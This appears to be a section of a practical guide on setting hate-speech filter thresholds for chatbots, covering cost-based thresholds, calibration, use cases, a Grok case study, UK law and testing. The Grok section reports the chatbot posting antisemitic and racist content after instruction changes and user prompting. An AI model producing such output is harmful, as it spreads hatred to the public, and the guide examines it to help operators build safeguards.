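Some misses are worse than others. In Elkan's card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount paid. Similarly, an operator might decide that missing a call for violence is 100 times as bad as a false block, and that missing "people from X are unreliable" is only 5 times as bad. The thresholds for blocking would then be about 0.01 and 0.17, respectively. A filter with a single confidence score for hate can't apply both, which is a practical reason to prefer a product that scores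 attacks and generalisations separately.

### When the score isn't a probability

The rule works only if p is calibrated for the operator's own traffic. A classifier calibrated on a balanced test set is too suspicious in a shop, where violations are rare. Elkan shows how to correct for this. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate in the test set and b′ is the base rate in the shop. Suppose b is 50%, b′ is 0.5% and the classifier gives a message a score of 0.9. The correction lowers the odds of a violation from 9 to about 0.045, a probability of about 4%. An operator who considers a missed violation 29 times as bad as a wrongly blocked message should still block the message, but one who considers it 5 times as bad should let it through. The correction assumes that both violations and acceptable messages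 in the shop resemble those in the test set. The result is only a rough guide, because questions about parcels seldom resemble test sentences about religion.

The rule also fails when scores are overconfident, because thresholds of 0.17 and 0.033 then block almost the same messages. Some models are better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard model for text and images that outputs only a label and has a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduces to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues left commercial filters out of their calibration study because the filters' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

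Keeping the usual threshold of 0.5 is also a choice about how strict to be. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models in South-East Asian languages, found that Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma reached their highest F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. Operators shouldn't copy that number, since the best threshold for F1 depends on what share of the test items are harmful.

When scores are too extreme but still rank texts correctly, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. Operators have to do this anyway if they can only pick a named level or if their filter measures severity. They can apply the cost rule to counts by first deciding how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. The next stricter level is worthwhile if it adds fewer false blocks than that for each extra violation it catches. In the invented shop from the previous section, moving from lenient to medium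 added about 5 false blocks per extra violation caught, and moving from medium to strict added 29. If a miss is as bad as 10 false blocks, the shop should stop at medium.

### Operations that favour strictness

South Australia's education department tested a chatbot called EdChat with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers in eight secondary schools. According to Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, the company's filter checked both the students' questions and the chatbot's answers, and the department's director of digital architecture called the filter "a must-have".

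A school chatbot's users are mostly minors, the school is responsible for its answers, and few homework questions require a derogatory generalisation. In trials up to 2024 with more than 10,000 students, 94% of student interactions were about school subjects, according to the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat*. A strict setting therefore risks blocking fewer legitimate requests than it would in a general-purpose chatbot.

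A strict filter might still block legitimate schoolwork. Students in the pilot used EdChat to research *Of Mice and Men*, a novel whose characters use racist slurs, and the filter might block a question that quotes one of them. When a student's message triggers EdChat's filter, the school may also receive a notification, which goes to the principal by default. That could bring help to a student who is being bullied, but it could also mean that a student has to explain a quotation from a set text.

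Hate also seems to be rare in schools' AI traffic. Education Week (2026) reports that it made up roughly 0.5% of flagged student interactions with AI tools, while 95% were attempts to get the tool to do the student's schoolwork. When hate is this rare, most of a hate filter's blocks could be mistakes.

The department does not appear to have published the hate level it chose for EdChat. After the trial, its chief information officer said in Microsoft's *EdChat* (2024) that the results gave it the confidence to "readjust some of those controls and settings for different cohorts". The pilot therefore supports using a filter in schools and adapting it to students' ages, but other schools can't learn from it which level to pick. For games, Microsoft similarly suggests a stricter threshold for children than for adults.

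A stricter setting is also justified when a chatbot speaks on behalf of a company or public body. A council's housing chatbot has no reason to generalise about a nationality, so a strict filter should seldom remove anything useful from its answers. If the chatbot told a tenant that people from a particular country are unreliable, the council would face a complaint about its own statement, and perhaps local press coverage.

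### Operations that count against it

On a discrimination complaints line, users have to quote the hateful remarks they are reporting. A typical message is "My manager said people from X are unreliable. How do I complain?" Blocking it may end the complaint, while letting through a hateful message does little harm, because the staff who read complaints expect such language. If wrongly blocking a message does ten times as much harm as missing a hateful one, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is hateful is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

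History teachers and their students need a chatbot that can report hateful generalisations in its answers as well. A student who asks what Nazi propaganda claimed about Jews needs to know the claims themselves, and a chatbot that can only call them "offensive" doesn't help with the lesson.

A patient using a health advice chatbot may report that a nurse dismissed her symptoms because "people from X exaggerate their pain". Workato recommends its low sensitivity setting for sexual content where users normally discuss professional health or safety topics. It gives no such advice for hate, but the same reasoning applies, because the patient has to mention the nurse's remark to get help.

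Moderation researchers are an extreme case because a more accurate filter would block more of their work, which involves pasting in hateful posts for the chatbot to classify. On a complaints line, a more accurate filter could help by recognising that the user is quoting someone else. For moderation research, the operator should record hits without blocking them or, if the supplier allows it, turn the hate filter off for approved users.

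### Different settings for messages and answers

Many operators should filter their chatbot's answers more strictly than users' messages, because a person reads the answers, while a message to a shop's chatbot usually reaches only software. A stricter setting also seems to add fewer false blocks for answers than for messages.

The cost rule strengthens the argument once it includes the cost of a correct block. Elkan's general version subtracts the cost of each correct decision:

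threshold = (false block − correct pass) / (false block − correct pass + miss − correct block)

A customer might write that people from X are unreliable and ask where the parcel is. If the filter blocks the message, the shop fails to answer the question whether or not the remark broke its policy. If the shop counts the unanswered question as a loss of 1 in both cases, a miss as a loss of 2 and a correct pass as no loss, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2 − 1), or 0.5, instead of the 0.33 from the simple rule. If a miss is no worse than the unanswered question, blocking can never leave the shop better off.

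When other people can see users' messages, as in a shared classroom chat, the operator has good reason to be strict about those messages as well as the chatbot's replies. If the filter misses a hateful message, the whole class sees it.

Even with a lenient filter on messages, users who quote hate may not get an answer, because a guard model may rate the answer partly by the question. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing chatbots' answers with a single space, which can't be harmful. After safe prompts, three versions of Llama Guard gave the blank answer an average probability of 62% to 63% of being safe. After unsafe prompts, the average was only 16% to 29%. An employee's complaint could therefore pass the filter on messages, but the filter on answers could still block harmless advice about it.

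The table lists suggested starting points for a severity filter whose strict setting blocks discriminatory generalisations and whose medium setting allows them. The suggestions are based on the drawbacks described above, not on measurements.

| Chatbot | Users' messages | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| School homework assistant | medium, or strict for younger pupils | strict, with exceptions for set texts |
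| Shop or council service | medium | strict |
| Discrimination complaints line | record only | medium, so that it can summarise a complaint |
| History teaching | lenient | lenient |
| Health advice | lenient | medium |
| Moderation research | record only or off | record only or off |

Not every product lets operators choose different levels for what users write and what the agent answers. PolyAI, for example, does not, though it does let them choose different levels for telephone calls and text chats.

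### Alternatives to blocking

Between clearly acceptable and clearly hateful texts lies an ambiguous band, where many generalisations and quotations fall. An operator can ask a person to check these cases. If the reviewer is always right and each review costs r, review is the cheapest option when

r / cost of a miss < p < 1 − r / cost of a false block

Suppose an operator assigns a penalty of 1 to a false block, 29 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. The operator should then allow texts whose probability of being hate speech is below about 0.017, block those above 0.5 and review those in between. Without review, the filter should block every text at 0.033 or above.

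Human review takes a lot of work. In the invented shop, the strict setting flags 3,088 messages that the medium setting lets through. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about 51 hours to check them and would find 103 violations. Customers also won't wait for a reviewer mid-chat, so human review suits complaints about blocked messages better. Microsoft recommends it for people who believe the filter wrongly flagged them.

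A stronger model can review ambiguous texts much faster than a person can. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a small guard model that decides a case alone only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. A poorly calibrated guard can look accurate because it decides only a few easy cases and passes on the rest. An operator should therefore check both how often the guard is right and what share of messages it handles alone.

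When an answer falls in the ambiguous band, the operator can have the chatbot write a new one, with an added instruction not to attribute traits to whole groups. The user waits a little longer but still gets help. If the second attempt also fails the filter, a fixed reply is a reasonable last resort.

For an ambiguous user message, a warning usually does less harm than a block. The chatbot can object to the remark and still help with the user's request, such as looking up a parcel, but only if the filter passes its classification to the chatbot's model instead of stopping the message.

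Logging is the cheapest alternative, but it doesn't protect anyone at the time. It suits users' messages better than the chatbot's answers, because logging a hateful answer doesn't stop the customer from reading it.

### What misses have cost: Grok

The best-known recent failure involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish surnames, according to FedScoop. It also claimed that Jews run Hollywood, according to The Independent. The posts ranged from praise of Hitler to stereotypes about Jews.

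Grok's offensive posts followed changes to its instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI told the chatbot over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blamed a code update on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions and affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI paused Grok's replies.

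The financial cost is disputed. FedScoop cites a WIRED report in which two sources said they believed the posts had lost xAI a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government. The agency responded that it treats all companies equally. The incident clearly damaged xAI's reputation, but on 14 July, days after the posts, the company announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

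A filter on the chatbot's answers could have made a large difference. Praise of Hitler is explicit enough that even a lenient setting should catch much of it, and a separate filter keeps working when someone changes the chatbot's instructions by mistake. The remarks about Jewish surnames are a better reason to choose a strict setting, because a lenient one might have classed them as stereotypes and allowed them. A filter on users' messages would have helped less, since xAI traced the failure to its own update. The company said it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), which suggests that it previously had no such check or one that was too weak.

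Grok produced hateful posts again in March 2026, this time at users' request. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes profane, racist replies about Islam and Hinduism after users asked for "vulgar" comments. Other replies mocked the victims of football disasters. X began an investigation, according to Sky News, cited in Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). LBC reports that many of the posts were deleted.

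Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026) blames the users, one of whom had told Grok not to "hold back". That is fair, but the posts still appeared publicly under Grok's name. As with Tay, checking users' messages would have helped little, because a request such as "do a vulgar post" contains no hate.

A stricter hate setting might not have stopped the football posts, because supporters of a club aren't a protected group. The same argument appeared in a Grok reply quoted by Roch Valley Radio. An operator who wants to block such content also needs a filter for harassment or insults.

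### Legal duties

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to deal with illegal hatred. After the March posts, the government said the Act covers chatbots that let users share content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in extreme cases a court can block the site.

The Act doesn't cover every chatbot. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom concluded in early 2026 that it couldn't investigate xAI's own Grok service because the service had no search function and didn't let users share content with each other. By that reasoning, a shop's private customer-service chatbot would probably have fallen outside the Act too, while Grok's public replies on X involve the platform's duties. The government said it would look at chatbots separately.

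Where the duty applies, it covers illegal hatred, a much narrower category than most hate policies cover. "People from X are unreliable" would rarely be illegal in Britain, so the duty is a strong reason to block attacks on groups but a weak reason to choose a level that also blocks generalisations. How quickly reports are handled also matters. The social network X agreed with Ofcom to assess reports of suspected illegal hate within 24 hours on average, but PoliticsHome's *X Accused Of Failing To Remove Racist Abuse Despite New Ofcom Commitments* (2026) reports that dozens of racist posts stayed online for more than 48 hours after people reported them.

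Apart from these rules, an operator may still be liable for what its chatbot tells people, as the German and Canadian decisions on false statements suggest. That risk comes from the chatbot's answers, so it gives the operator little reason to filter users' messages more strictly.

### Is the strictest setting the safe default?

The argument for the strictest setting is persuasive for the chatbot's answers, because a wrongly blocked customer can rephrase but a hateful post can't be taken back. Some operators will want the same setting for customers' messages, but that overlooks people who need to repeat hateful words to report them.

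The employee who quotes the manager's remark about people from X can rephrase the blocked message only by leaving out the remark, which is the evidence. The wording of the fixed reply can make this worse. When a user's text fails the filter in IBM's Prompt Lab, a tool for trying out prompts, the notice reads "The input was rejected as inappropriate". Someone who had just described abuse on a complaints line would be told that their own message was the problem.

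The operator may never learn about this harm, because an employee who gives up on a complaint leaves at most a log entry, while a hateful answer can make the news. The problem also would not show up in an average false-positive rate unless the operator tested reports of abuse separately.

No published study seems to have measured how often chatbot filters block people who report abuse, but the audits show that filters flag counterspeech and harmless mentions of groups, so the risk is real. An operator with no time for testing could set the filter to strict for the chatbot's answers and medium for users' messages, and put a phone number or e-mail address in the fixed reply so that a blocked user can still reach a person.

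Operators have a better case for starting strict and relaxing the filter later, as South Australia's education department was prepared to do with EdChat. However, recording what the filter flags without blocking it provides much of the same evidence.

### Testing a setting

An operator can compare levels on its own traffic in six steps:

1. Write down the policy, and decide whether it allows "People from X are unreliable" in a user's message and in an answer.
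2. Take a random sample of real messages and answers. Have two people label them without seeing the filter's verdicts, and settle their disagreements.
3. Add test sentences that the sample may not contain: the plain generalisation (sentence 2), the employee's complaint about the manager (sentence 6) and the counterspeech "It's wrong to say that people from X are unreliable" (sentence 7). Write versions of each about different groups.
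4. Run everything through two adjacent levels, with messages and answers counted separately.
5. Label a sample of the real traffic that only the stricter level flags, and divide the false blocks by the violations. Choose the stricter level if a miss costs more false blocks than that.
6. Check the errors for each group, and keep the test set for later.

For most operators, the complaint and the counterspeech should pass at every level they consider. If the stricter level blocks either, the operator needs an exception, a different action or the more lenient level.

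Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category. A filter that catches all 50 violations may still miss others in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n examples is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. With 50 examples, the miss rate could therefore be about 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 examples. The same formula applies to false blocks, so a filter that allows all 50 reports of abuse in a test could still block about 6% of such reports.

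If 0.5% of messages break the policy, an operator would need a random sample of about 10,000 messages to find 50 violations. Searching the logs for violations or writing examples is quicker, but the results then apply only to violations like the ones tested.

Small samples also make it harder to compare levels. The 7 violations in the previous section's sample of 200 messages suggest about 28 false blocks per violation, but the true number could plausibly be from 13 to 70. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 100 false blocks can safely choose the stricter level, but one who considers it as bad as 30 needs a larger sample.

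The operator should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the filter or the chatbot's model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied filters that read a language model's internal activity and kept the same thresholds after the model was updated. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The filter still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. Choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts restored the original rate.

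Most filters that operators can buy seem to analyse the text itself, so a new chatbot model wouldn't affect them in the same way, though it could change the answers they have to check. Between tests, a weekly review of flagged conversations, which PolyAI recommends, can reveal a sudden rise in false blocks but not misses, because the filter never flagged them.
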